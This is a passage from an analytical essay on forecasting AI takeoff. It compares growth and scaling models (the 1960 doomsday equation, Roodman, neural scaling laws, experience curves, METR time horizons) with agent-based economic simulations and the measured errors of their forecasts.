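Bettencourt, Yang and colleagues had already replied in *The interpretation of urban scaling analysis in time* (2020) that exponents measured over time mix the effect of size with growth that would have happened anyway. If pay rises 4% a year across the country and a city's population grows 1% a year, the city's total wages grow about 5%, which gives an exponent of 5 even if size has no effect on pay. With population growth of only 0.1% a year, the exponent would be 41.

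Some studies find scaling effects within individual cities as they grow. *Scaling trajectories of cities* reports that wages rose more than proportionally with population in every Swedish urban area, though the result was not robust for the smaller ones. *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* reviews the dispute over such effects and cites work by Hong and colleagues, who found that exponents measured across cities correlate with those measured within a city over time, once national trends are removed.

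The reply doesn't justify the growth equation, though. It defends r as a measure of the effect of size, all else being equal, but the 2007 equation uses r to predict how a city changes over time and holds c constant. If pay rises across the country for reasons unrelated to city size, c rises, and the equation leaves out most of what drives growth.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

A fit to one system over a long time avoids the problem of comparing different cities. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, made such a fit for the whole world. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted:

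N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year, and N becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. The three engineers derived the form of the curve from an assumption about cooperation. Crowding slows the growth of animal populations because animals compete for food, but a larger human population might grow faster because people can communicate and join forces against nature. Their fit corresponds to r = 2.01 in the takeoff equation.

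On average, the curve was within about 7% of the historical estimates. The table compares the curve with later milestones, using dates from Johansen and Sornette (2001), *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*.

| Year | World population (billions) | 1960 formula (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1927 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 |
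| 1974 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.6 |

The formula gave 205 billion people for the start of 2026. The actual population is about 8.3 billion, according to United Nations projections.

Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the forecast looked right until the 1990s. But population growth had fallen below the forecast rate much earlier. It peaked at 2.1% a year around 1970 and averaged 1.7% between 1974 and 1987, when the formula required 2.2%. The total stayed above the curve for some years only because it had been ahead at the start. Anyone who checked only population size would have noticed the failure a decade or two after it began. A forecaster of AI takeoff who tracks a benchmark score but not its rate of change could make the same mistake.

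Growth slowed because richer societies stopped turning extra output into extra people. This broke a feedback loop in which, for most of history, better technology had fed more people and more people had produced better technology. Nothing in the data before 1958 showed that this would happen. The published margin of error, 5.5 years either way, covered only the uncertainty in fitting the curve, not the chance that the curve would stop applying.

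Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objects that the doomsday paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster, its main author, never expected a singularity. The paper's text partly supports this. Von Foerster and his co-authors proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold the population steady by cutting the average family to just over two children. But they also wrote that the pattern behind the curve would hold for at least three more generations.

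Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could restore the missing link between economic output and the number of minds working on technology. If companies can buy AI researchers, output would again increase that number, and much faster than births ever did. Economic growth models already include this loop, which runs through chips and income. The population record is a reason to take the loop seriously, but it reflects the old link through births, so the strength of the new link has to be measured from data on AI.

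### Later fits to long-run growth

Johansen and Sornette repeated the exercise with world population, world output and stock-market indices, including a version of the Dow Jones that goes back to 1790. They put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, but the date depends on the form of the curve. They got 2052 by adding oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches, which gives the curve more freedom to fit bumps in the data. A plain power law fitted to population gave 2078, and they warned that many different curves fit about equally well.

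They read a singularity as the sign of an abrupt change of regime, not as a forecast of an infinite population, and they took the peak in population growth around 1970 as evidence that the change had already begun. This makes the claim hard to test, because faster growth would fit the curve and slower growth would fit the change of regime.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, estimated gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and fitted a model in which random shocks push growth up or down and their effects carry forward. When the model starts in the Stone Age, it produces histories that take off thousands of years apart. When it starts in 2019, it gives a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and a 1 in 10^69 chance of no explosion.

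No one should be that confident in a forecast about the world economy, and Roodman isn't. He notes that the figures leave out the possibility that the model has the wrong structure. He also ran a hindcast, refitting the model to the data before each of 14 dates and comparing its predictions with what happened next. If the model were right, the outcomes would be spread evenly across the percentiles of its predictions. Instead, it underestimated the Industrial Revolution, with output above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913. The last four outcomes, all since 1990, were low in the predicted range because the model overestimated growth.

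*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman's, attributes the recent slow growth to the same mechanism that made the 1960 forecast fail. In models like Jones's, where ideas get harder to find, growth can accelerate only if higher output leads to more people. Such a model can fit both the long acceleration and the lack of acceleration since about 1880, which Roodman's single curve cannot.

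Roodman treats the infinity as a sign of instability. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. Like Ord, he notes that delays rule out a literal infinity but not enormous growth. His work is therefore better evidence that steady growth is not guaranteed than that growth will explode by any particular date.

### Neural scaling laws

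AI researchers also use scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the resources used to train it. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, and its error, or loss, measures how badly it predicts. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of language models falls as a power of the compute used in training, with an exponent of about −0.05, as long as model size and the amount of data grow with it. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much. Later versions of the law include a minimum loss, because the next word can't always be predicted.

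Neural scaling laws rest on better comparisons than urban ones. Researchers can train a series of models by the same recipe, changing only their size and the amount of data, so the larger model is a scaled-up version of the smaller one, which no one can do with cities. This advantage disappears when someone compares models released in different years, because their training methods and data also differ. General progress is then mixed into the effect of size, much as it is in the city data.

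Neural scaling laws have no time variable. Compute is an input that depends on spending on chips, and a lower loss does not by itself produce more compute. If training compute rises four- to fivefold a year, as it did between 2010 and 2024, the law implies that loss falls about 7% a year, but the loss stops falling if companies stop buying chips. The law alone therefore does not imply a takeoff or rule one out.

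The neural scaling law could supply one part of a feedback loop. A 1% gain in the efficiency of training software acts like 1% more compute, so it lowers loss by about 0.05%. If a 1% fall in loss makes AI s percent more productive at research, that gain raises research productivity by about 0.05s percent. At the value of β = 1 that Davidson and colleagues use for software research, better models alone would sustain acceleration only if s were above 20. More efficient software also lets a company run more copies of its AI researchers, which adds to the effect. The scaling law provides the 0.05 but not s, which depends on what a model can do at a given loss.

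### Sudden abilities and the meaning of emergence

Researchers have long disputed how a model's loss relates to its abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which large models have but small models lack, and which nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of about 100 papers, gives three-digit addition as an example. Accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), 8% for one with 13 billion, and 80% for one with 175 billion.

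Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. For example, a ten-step task might count as solved only if every step is right.

| Accuracy on each step | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy per step can improve smoothly while the share of solved tasks stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored some of the same abilities on a continuous scale, the improvement looked gradual rather than sudden.

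The dispute was still open in 2025. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that Wei's group and other researchers question how generally the smooth result holds, as does the survey. Another group attributes many of the abilities to a predictable improvement in how well larger models learn from examples in the prompt.

For forecasting takeoff, both sides may be partly right. If a smooth measure underlies the jump, a forecaster who has it can predict the jump. But the jump would still matter in practice, because an AI researcher that gets one step in ten wrong may ruin most long experiments, while one that gets one step in a thousand wrong finishes nearly all of them. s would then be small at some levels of loss and very large at others, so an estimate of s from today's models could be far too low for the next ones.

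Krakauer and his co-authors, all affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute, think that both sides use the word "emergence" too loosely. In complexity science, a property is emergent if a few large-scale variables can describe and predict the system without tracking its parts. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and density to calculate how it flows, without tracking any molecules. Sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A program that works only when its last line is in place improves suddenly without any emergence.

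They are equally sceptical of comparisons with phase transitions. Temperature is a single number that an experimenter can adjust, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines billions of parameters with a vast body of human writing. They think that showing a model has entered a new phase requires evidence that its internal organisation has changed, and they find a few candidates. In one study of networks of the type used for images, the statistical pattern of the learned features changed just as the network's error began to fall again. In another, a model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello appeared to form an internal picture of the board, although later work suggested that this picture was a large collection of rules of thumb.

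A reorganisation inside a model that comes before or along with a new ability could be a warning sign that scores cannot provide. So far, no one has shown that such changes predict which abilities will appear, or when.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish capability from intelligence. They use "intelligence" to mean solving many problems with few ideas and little effort, and they consider emergent intelligence unproven in language models. The distinction has little bearing on takeoff, because a feedback loop in AI research needs systems that produce useful results at an affordable cost, whether or not a human scientist would find their methods elegant.

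## Technology improvement curves and their forecast errors

Researchers who study the falling cost of technologies have measured the errors in their forecasts by running hindcasts for dozens of technologies. Most of their cost records come from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. By contrast, the margin of error on the 1960 population forecast did not measure how often such forecasts fail. Apart from Roodman's hindcast of world output, there are no comparable tests of takeoff models.

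### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former head of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, Moore's law is the claim that a technology's cost p falls by a constant percentage each year:

p = p_0 e^(μt)

Here p_0 is the starting cost, t is time in years and μ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost. For solar modules, μ has been about −0.10, which means the cost has fallen by roughly 10% a year.

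Wright's law is older. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright related the cost of aircraft to cumulative production, Q, the total number ever made:

p = aQ^(−w)

If each doubling of Q cuts the cost by 20%, w is 0.32. The two laws give the same curve when production grows exponentially. For example, if production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 11% a year.

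Béla Nagy and colleagues compared these laws and several variants in 2013, using hindcasts for 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law "not far behind", according to a passage quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond and colleagues (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law forecast too high a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

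The choice between them matters much more for takeoff, because only Wright's law lets faster production speed up improvement. Suppose that a 1% fall in price raises yearly purchases by ε percent. Yearly production is then proportional to p^(−ε), and p is proportional to Q^(−w), so:

dQ/dt = DQ^(wε)

The constant D sets the size of the market. This is the basic takeoff equation with r = wε. At w = 0.32, growth is hyperbolic if a 1% price cut raises purchases by more than 3.1%. Under Moore's law, by contrast, the cost falls at the same rate however much people buy. Data from periods of steady production growth can hardly show whether Wright's law or Moore's law would hold if production accelerated.

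### How far forecasts have missed

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, began with cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to industrial chemicals and milk. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They used the five most recent yearly changes at each possible year in a record to forecast the cost in every later year, up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check.

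Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock with a typical size of K. A lucky year lowers the cost for good, whereas in a model that fits a straight trend line, the cost returns to the line. To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and add τ times the average of the last m yearly changes. The expected squared error, in units of K², is:

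(m−1)/(m−3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks. They accumulate, so this part of the error would grow with the horizon even if the forecaster knew μ exactly. The term τ²/m comes from the error in the estimate of μ. A short record gives a poor estimate, and its error is added again for every year of the forecast. The factor in front arises because the forecaster also has to estimate K. The table gives the square root of the whole expression, which is the typical error in multiples of K.

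| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes | 16 yearly changes | 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 5.9 |

The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted and actual errors matched well. They then used 33 yearly changes to forecast the price of solar modules. Their central forecast was that the price would keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. The 95% range for 2030 runs from about an eighth of the central forecast to eight times it.

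The hindcasts also give a rough base rate for acceleration. If progress usually sped up, the forecasts would have been too cautious on average. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that progress was slightly slower than forecast. But they chose the 53 technologies using the full records, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. They dropped 13 others, including nuclear electricity, which grew more expensive. The error rates therefore apply to technologies that went on to improve, and a forecaster can't be sure in advance which ones will.

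### Design complexity

Farmer and Lafond measure each technology's rate of improvement without explaining it. McNerney and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, derive that rate from how many parts of a design depend on one another. In their model, an engineer picks a part and randomly assigns new costs to it and the parts that depend on it. The engineer keeps the change only if the combined cost of these parts falls.

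Let c be the cost of a typical part relative to its starting cost, and d the number of parts in a cluster. As c falls, the chance that a random new version of one part is at least as cheap shrinks in proportion to c^γ, where γ measures how hard a single part is to improve. To lower the cost of the cluster, all d new parts must be about that cheap at once, and the chance of this is proportional to c^(dγ). Because each success cuts the cost by a similar fraction, the cost falls in proportion to the number of attempts raised to the power −1/(dγ). With γ = 1, a tenfold cost reduction takes about ten times as many attempts if parts are independent, but 1,000 times as many if each cluster has three parts.

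This gives one possible origin for Jones's β. If A is 1/c and research effort is the number of attempts, each attempt raises A by an amount proportional to A^(1−dγ), so β = dγ. With λ = 1, fully automated software research would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips if dγ were below 1. A company that divided its training system into modules that teams can improve separately would lower d, which might bring dγ closer to that threshold.

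The calculation is harder for real designs because some parts affect many more parts than others do. A few highly connected parts can then hold back the whole technology, and progress may come in rare jumps separated by long pauses. McNerney and his colleagues also assume blind trial and error, but AI tools that predict which changes will work would make attempts more productive, much as a higher θ does in the model by Agrawal and colleagues.

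### Solar power, batteries and the experts

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) used these methods to forecast energy costs. It added random shocks to Wright's law to calculate a range of future costs for technologies such as solar power and batteries under three scenarios: a fast move away from fossil fuels, a slow one, and none. Solar power and batteries become cheapest in the fast scenario, because it involves building the most of them.

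Projections from most large energy-economy models were far too pessimistic about renewables. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. Costs actually fell about 15% a year, or 80% over the decade, compared with 23% in the average projection. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

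Improvement curves also missed some of the acceleration. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 study that compared expert forecasts with curves based on Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. The curves did better than the experts, but both tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. One likely reason is that governments had begun to support these technologies much more strongly. A method that is accurate on average across many technologies can therefore underestimate progress in a whole group of them when conditions change for that group.

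### METR's time horizons

The best-known improvement curve for AI capability tracks the length of the tasks that models can finish, as measured by the independent evaluator METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it pays professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. METR then runs each model on the same tasks, fits a curve for how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This length, the 50% time horizon, measures a task's difficulty by how long a person takes to do it, and the model usually works several times faster.

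METR's original paper (March 2025) found that AI models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up in 2024. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 110 days, or 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. If the trend continues, the horizon will be about 270 hours a year later, ten times as long.

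Farmer and Lafond's formula can give a rough error band for such a forecast. The values below come from METR, with about one leading model a year.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
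| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Over these seven years the horizon grew about fourfold a year, doubling every 5.8 months on average. The yearly shocks are very large, with K at about 1.1, compared with 0.15 for solar modules. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more erratic. Their straight-line fit gives a K of 1.1 for this rate of improvement, although no technology in their sample improved so fast. Starting from 27 hours, the formula gives a central forecast of about 110 hours a year later, with an 80% range from 19 to 670 hours.

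The forecast of 270 hours lies well inside that range. But the range is for the average trend since 2019, and the 3.6-month trend is too recent to have its own, because the formula needs at least four steps and the table has only two after March 2024. Using every model release would add points, but they would be unevenly spaced and contain a lot of measurement error. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The random walk also allows the horizon to fall below 27 hours, although a record of the best model so far can't decrease.

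The growth rate is more reliable than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the series to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could move all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 270-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 120 to 620 hours. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks are.

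A forecast of time horizons on METR's tasks isn't a forecast for everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with records from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimated that the best models in September 2026 had a horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale at 80% reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own research work, which implies an OpenAI figure of about 12 minutes. Naam converted the 26.7 hours from scores on a different index, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

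### The cost of a benchmark score

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is more like the data Farmer and Lafond tested, because it is a price for a fixed standard of work. It also resembles Burtsev's measure of research capability. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this cost had been falling about 13-fold a year. In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistor costs fell about 1.6-fold a year, and the cost of DNA sequencing, which fell fastest in their sample, about 2.3-fold.

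The rate at which cost falls varies greatly from one benchmark to another. In Epoch AI's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a rate of more than 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study that found 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. An average of 13-fold a year is therefore a poor guide to the next benchmark, and an error band calculated for one score would not apply to others.

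### Telling a new trend from noise or a new test

Farmer and Lafond's error rates reflect ordinary changes of trend, because several of the technologies they studied went through such changes. Takeoff would be a less familiar kind of change, in which a technology takes over the research that improves it. Computing is the nearest precedent, since engineers have long used computers to design better ones. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and they suggest that Moore's law may hold only for spans of about 50 years or less.

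Noise can hide even a large change of trend. Suppose a doubling time shortened from 5.8 months to 3.6 months. With shocks as large as those in METR's yearly series, the extra growth would take about six years to reach twice the size of the accumulated noise. That estimate is probably too long, because some of what the calculation treats as noise may be the change of trend itself. If the shocks were half as large, it would take a year and a half. Correlation between successive years' shocks also makes a run of good years weaker evidence of a change. With the correlation that Farmer and Lafond used, growth would beat an unchanged trend two years in a row 32% of the time, compared with 25% if the years were independent.

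The unit of measurement can also make steady progress look uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI varies with its length. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but climbs steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could account for part of the jump in time horizons from 4 to 50 minutes between March 2024 and February 2025, but not for the rise from 50 minutes to 12 hours over the following year, which was above the 2-to-30-minute range.

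The 12 hours measured in February 2026 and the 27 hours measured in November are also hard to compare, because the later figure comes from new and harder tasks. METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours on the old tasks were unreliable. A doubling time calculated from these two figures would be about eight months, which might lead someone to conclude that progress had slowed sharply.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the past trend to predict a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once, Cotra called this forecast far too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and raised it to over 100 hours. The 27 hours that METR reported in November falls within the original range, but it can't show which forecast was right, because both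 were about tasks like the ones METR used earlier.

Evaluators can separate progress from a change of test by running the same older models on both sets of tasks. If the models' horizons are half as long on the new set, evaluators need to double the later results before joining the two series. They can also check several measures. Epoch AI tested four for a change of trend and found a clear acceleration in several around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Its measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of tasks.

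A single jump can also look like a faster trend until enough later models arrive. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data on Anthropic's models and suggested that both had happened, with a jump at the Mythos model and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. METR had rejected a jump alone as the explanation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's own estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

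A better test of takeoff would be to publish rival forecasts in advance and see which one fails. Suppose one forecaster expects the horizon to keep doubling every 3.6 months, and another expects each doubling to take 10% less time than the last, reaching a singularity after three years. Starting from 27 hours, they would predict about 270 and 390 hours after one year, which are too close to distinguish with current measurements. After two years they would predict about 2,700 and 37,000 hours. The second figure is around 18 years of full-time work, and no evaluator can time people on tasks that long. Cotra also doubts that the measure still makes sense at such lengths, because people usually split large projects into shorter tasks and work on them in parallel.

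## Agent-based simulations of economies and of AI progress

An agent-based model is a computer simulation of many individual actors, called agents, that each follow their own rules. The modeller runs it to see what the agents produce together. Unlike an improvement curve, which only extends a trend, an agent-based model represents the people and companies that produce the trend. It can easily include the variety, networks and out-of-equilibrium behaviour that complexity researchers emphasise, so their approach should have the most to add to the growth models here.

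### How to build an agent-based model

The economist Thomas Schelling devised one of the simplest agent-based models in the 1960s. As Axtell and Farmer recount in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* (2025), agents of two colours live on a grid. An agent is content if at least three of its eight neighbours share its colour, and otherwise moves to a place where it would be content. The grid ends up highly segregated even though every agent would be content with five neighbours of the other colour, so nobody could infer the outcome from a typical agent's preferences.

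A model of a real economy needs far more detail. *Quantitative agent-based models* (Farmer, 2025) describes how a team modeled the housing market in Washington DC. The team chose the actors, banks and up to 100,000 households, and then gave each a set of rules. A seller asks about 5% more than similar houses recently sold for, then cuts the price by about 10% every month or so until the house sells or the seller gives up. A buyer expects recent price trends to continue.

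The modeller also has to decide who interacts with whom. In the housing model, buyers search for houses in their price range, so the links between agents change every month. Other models use a fixed network, such as one linking suppliers to customers. The modeller then has to set the agents' starting conditions. The Washington team gave its households incomes and wealth that matched real data for 1997.

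Calibration means choosing the numbers in a model's rules, such as how much of its income a household will spend on housing. The Washington team took each number from records of the relevant behaviour, such as census data on household spending, without looking at the house prices it wanted to explain. Adjusting all the numbers until the output matches history is easier, but a model with enough adjustable numbers can match almost anything.

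Finally, the modeller runs the program many times. The program sets some details at random, such as which houses come up for sale, so the results differ between runs, and their spread shows how much depends on chance. The Washington model covered 1997 to 2010 and roughly reproduced the city's housing bubble, though its peak came too early and was too high. The team fed in the mortgage terms that banks actually offered each year and the number of people who moved in and out, so the result was not a 13-year forecast.

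### The case for the method, and the objections

Standard models rely on representative, optimising actors partly because their equations would otherwise be too hard to solve. An agent-based model doesn't have to find anyone's best decision, so it can include millions of different agents and use data on individual households and firms that an aggregate model can't use. Axtell and Farmer see the method mostly as a complement to standard models, and expect forecasting results to decide between the two where they compete.

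The most common objection to agent-based models is that they have too many free parameters. Trying five values for each of ten parameters takes almost ten million combinations, and each combination needs many runs. Farmer replies that standard models have the same problem. A typical central bank model has 40 or 50 free parameters, and economists estimate them from about 300 quarterly observations since the Second World War. Farmer's student Samuel Wiese found that the usual data series can be compressed into about 500 bytes. Data on individual households and firms contain much more information.

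This reply is good for housing, where public records cover thousands of sales, but weaker for AI research, because only a few companies work at the frontier and they keep most of their records private.

Critics also complain that modellers choose the rules by hand. Farmer concedes this, but lists ways to base rules on evidence, including surveys, laboratory experiments and data on past decisions. Even a well-measured rule can fail if people change their behaviour when circumstances change, an argument that economists associate with Robert Lucas. Farmer prefers to address this by letting the agents learn. The modeller trains them under the old conditions, trains them again under the new ones, and compares their behaviour. But there are many possible learning methods, and someone still has to find out which best matches how real people learn. In a takeoff, the new conditions would include AI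 systems that do most research, and no one has data on how companies or governments would behave under those conditions.

It can also be hard to tell why a simulation produced a given result. Axtell and Farmer call each run a "sufficiency theorem" because it proves that certain starting conditions and rules are enough to produce an outcome, but not that they are necessary, since other rules might produce the same outcome. Modellers can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. For example, when the Washington team kept mortgage terms as they were in 1997, the simulated bubble almost disappeared. This identifies the change in mortgage terms as the cause in the model. Whether it was also the cause in Washington depends on how realistic the model's other rules are.

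To forecast with an agent-based model, the modeller needs a starting state for every household and firm, and usually has to invent many of them. Aggregate models avoid this difficulty because they start from published national totals. If the invented states are inconsistent with each other, the simulated economy spends its first months adjusting, which makes the forecast unreliable. Axtell and Farmer call this an open problem.

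### Britain's economy in the pandemic

The best-known forecast from this school dates from 21 May 2020, two months into Britain's first lockdown. A team based mainly at Oxford predicted that British output in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than in the last quarter of 2019. The later official estimate was 22.1%. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) reports that the median forecast from a group of institutions and financial firms was a fall of 16.6%, and the Bank of England's was a fall of 30%.

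The model simulates 55 industries day by day. Each industry receives orders, produces what it can with the workers and materials it has, and reorders to refill its stocks. If a supplier shuts down, its customers keep producing until their stocks run out, so shortages reach different industries at different times. Falling demand spreads in the opposite direction, from shops and restaurants to their suppliers.

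The team's main innovation was how it treated missing inputs. It asked industry analysts, for each pair of industries, whether one could keep producing for two months without the other's input. Steelmakers can't do without iron or energy, but they can do without restaurants, which appear among their inputs presumably because steel companies run canteens and entertain clients. The choice of rule makes a large difference. Suppose iron makes up 20% of a steelmaker's costs, and the iron supply falls to 60% of normal while restaurant meals fall to 10%.

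| Rule for missing inputs | Steel output |
|---|---|
| Every input is essential | 10% of normal |
| Only critical inputs are essential | 60% of normal |
| Other inputs can replace iron (Cobb-Douglas) | about 90% of normal |

(The last row ignores the restaurants, whose share of costs is tiny.)

The accuracy of the total was partly luck. The model's average error for a single industry was 14 percentage points, so errors in different industries must have largely cancelled out. It did badly on car manufacturing and air transport. Farmer, who was on the team, said in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Doyne Farmer on Complexity and Predicting Technological Progress* that "we did get lucky in a few respects". The total alone also can't confirm the rule for missing inputs. When Pichler and colleagues reran the model with other assumptions, they found that milder shocks could offset a more rigid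 rule, and vice versa, so several combinations fitted the fall in output about equally well.

The team also did not have to predict the shock, because the lockdown had already begun. It estimated the lockdown's direct effects separately, from data on who could work at home and from a 2006 American study of how a flu epidemic would change spending. It then used the model to work out how those effects would spread.

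It is doubtful whether the model counts as agent-based. It has one firm per industry and one household for the whole country. Farmer writes that "in a sense this model is not even an agent-based model", because no agents make decisions in it. Its success is evidence for modeling a network of industries over time without assuming equilibrium, but not for simulating a varied population.

Forecasters of takeoff could adapt the survey by asking AI researchers, input by input, whether their work could continue for two months without new chips, fresh training data or human review. The answers would identify likely bottlenecks and suggest which would constrain progress first, whereas growth models usually reduce bottlenecks to a single elasticity. The answers would hold only for the short run, since companies find substitutes if they have years to look.

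### Austria, person by person

Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, built a model much closer to the method's ideal. It represents every person in Austria, almost nine million, along with firms in 62 industries, the government and a bank. The model aims to be data-driven in both of the ways that Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona distinguish in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024): its agents start from real data on individuals or firms, and its output is meant to follow real data over time.

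The agents follow simple rules. Households spend a fixed share of their expected income. Firms plan to produce what customers ordered last quarter, adjusted for expected growth. All agents predict growth and inflation with an AR(1) model, which estimates the next value of a series from its latest one.

Poledna and colleagues tested the model with a hindcast. They ran it 500 times from each of 39 starting quarters between 2010 and 2019 and compared each average with what happened over the next three years. Its errors for output tended to be lower than those of a vector autoregression, a standard statistical method that predicts several variables from their own recent values, but the difference was not statistically significant. The vector autoregression was also a fairly weak benchmark, since another common statistical model had less than half its error for output one year ahead. The hindcast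 used revised figures, including tables of trade between industries that Austria publishes only after four or five years, so a forecaster could not have made the same predictions at the time.

In *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*, Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025) rebuilt the model and tested whether its large number of agents improved its forecasts. They ran it at different scales, from one simulated person for every 100,000 Austrians to one for every Austrian. The table shows how much the model reduced the error in forecasting output compared with an AR(1) formula alone. A negative number means the agent-based model did worse.

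| Real people per simulated person | One quarter ahead | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.0% | −1.0% | −4.9% |
| 1,000 | 8.1% | 1.2% | −8.8% |
| 1 | 7.8% | 1.9% | −2.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the number of agents did not affect accuracy. Di Domenico and colleagues suggest that this is because the simulated population, though huge, hardly varies. All firms in an industry use the same production recipe, all households follow the same spending rule, and everyone shares the same expectations. Those expectations come from the AR(1) formula, so it is not surprising that the model's forecasts resemble the formula's. When the researchers adapted the model to Italy, it failed to predict the debt crisis of 2011 to 2013.

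The Austrian model matches simple methods in normal times, but not because of the features that set complexity research apart. Unlike the simple methods, it can provide a forecast for each industry, which is one reason central banks have taken an interest. The Bank of Canada already uses a model of this type alongside its conventional ones, and *Agent-based modeling at central banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such models have become effective complementary tools.

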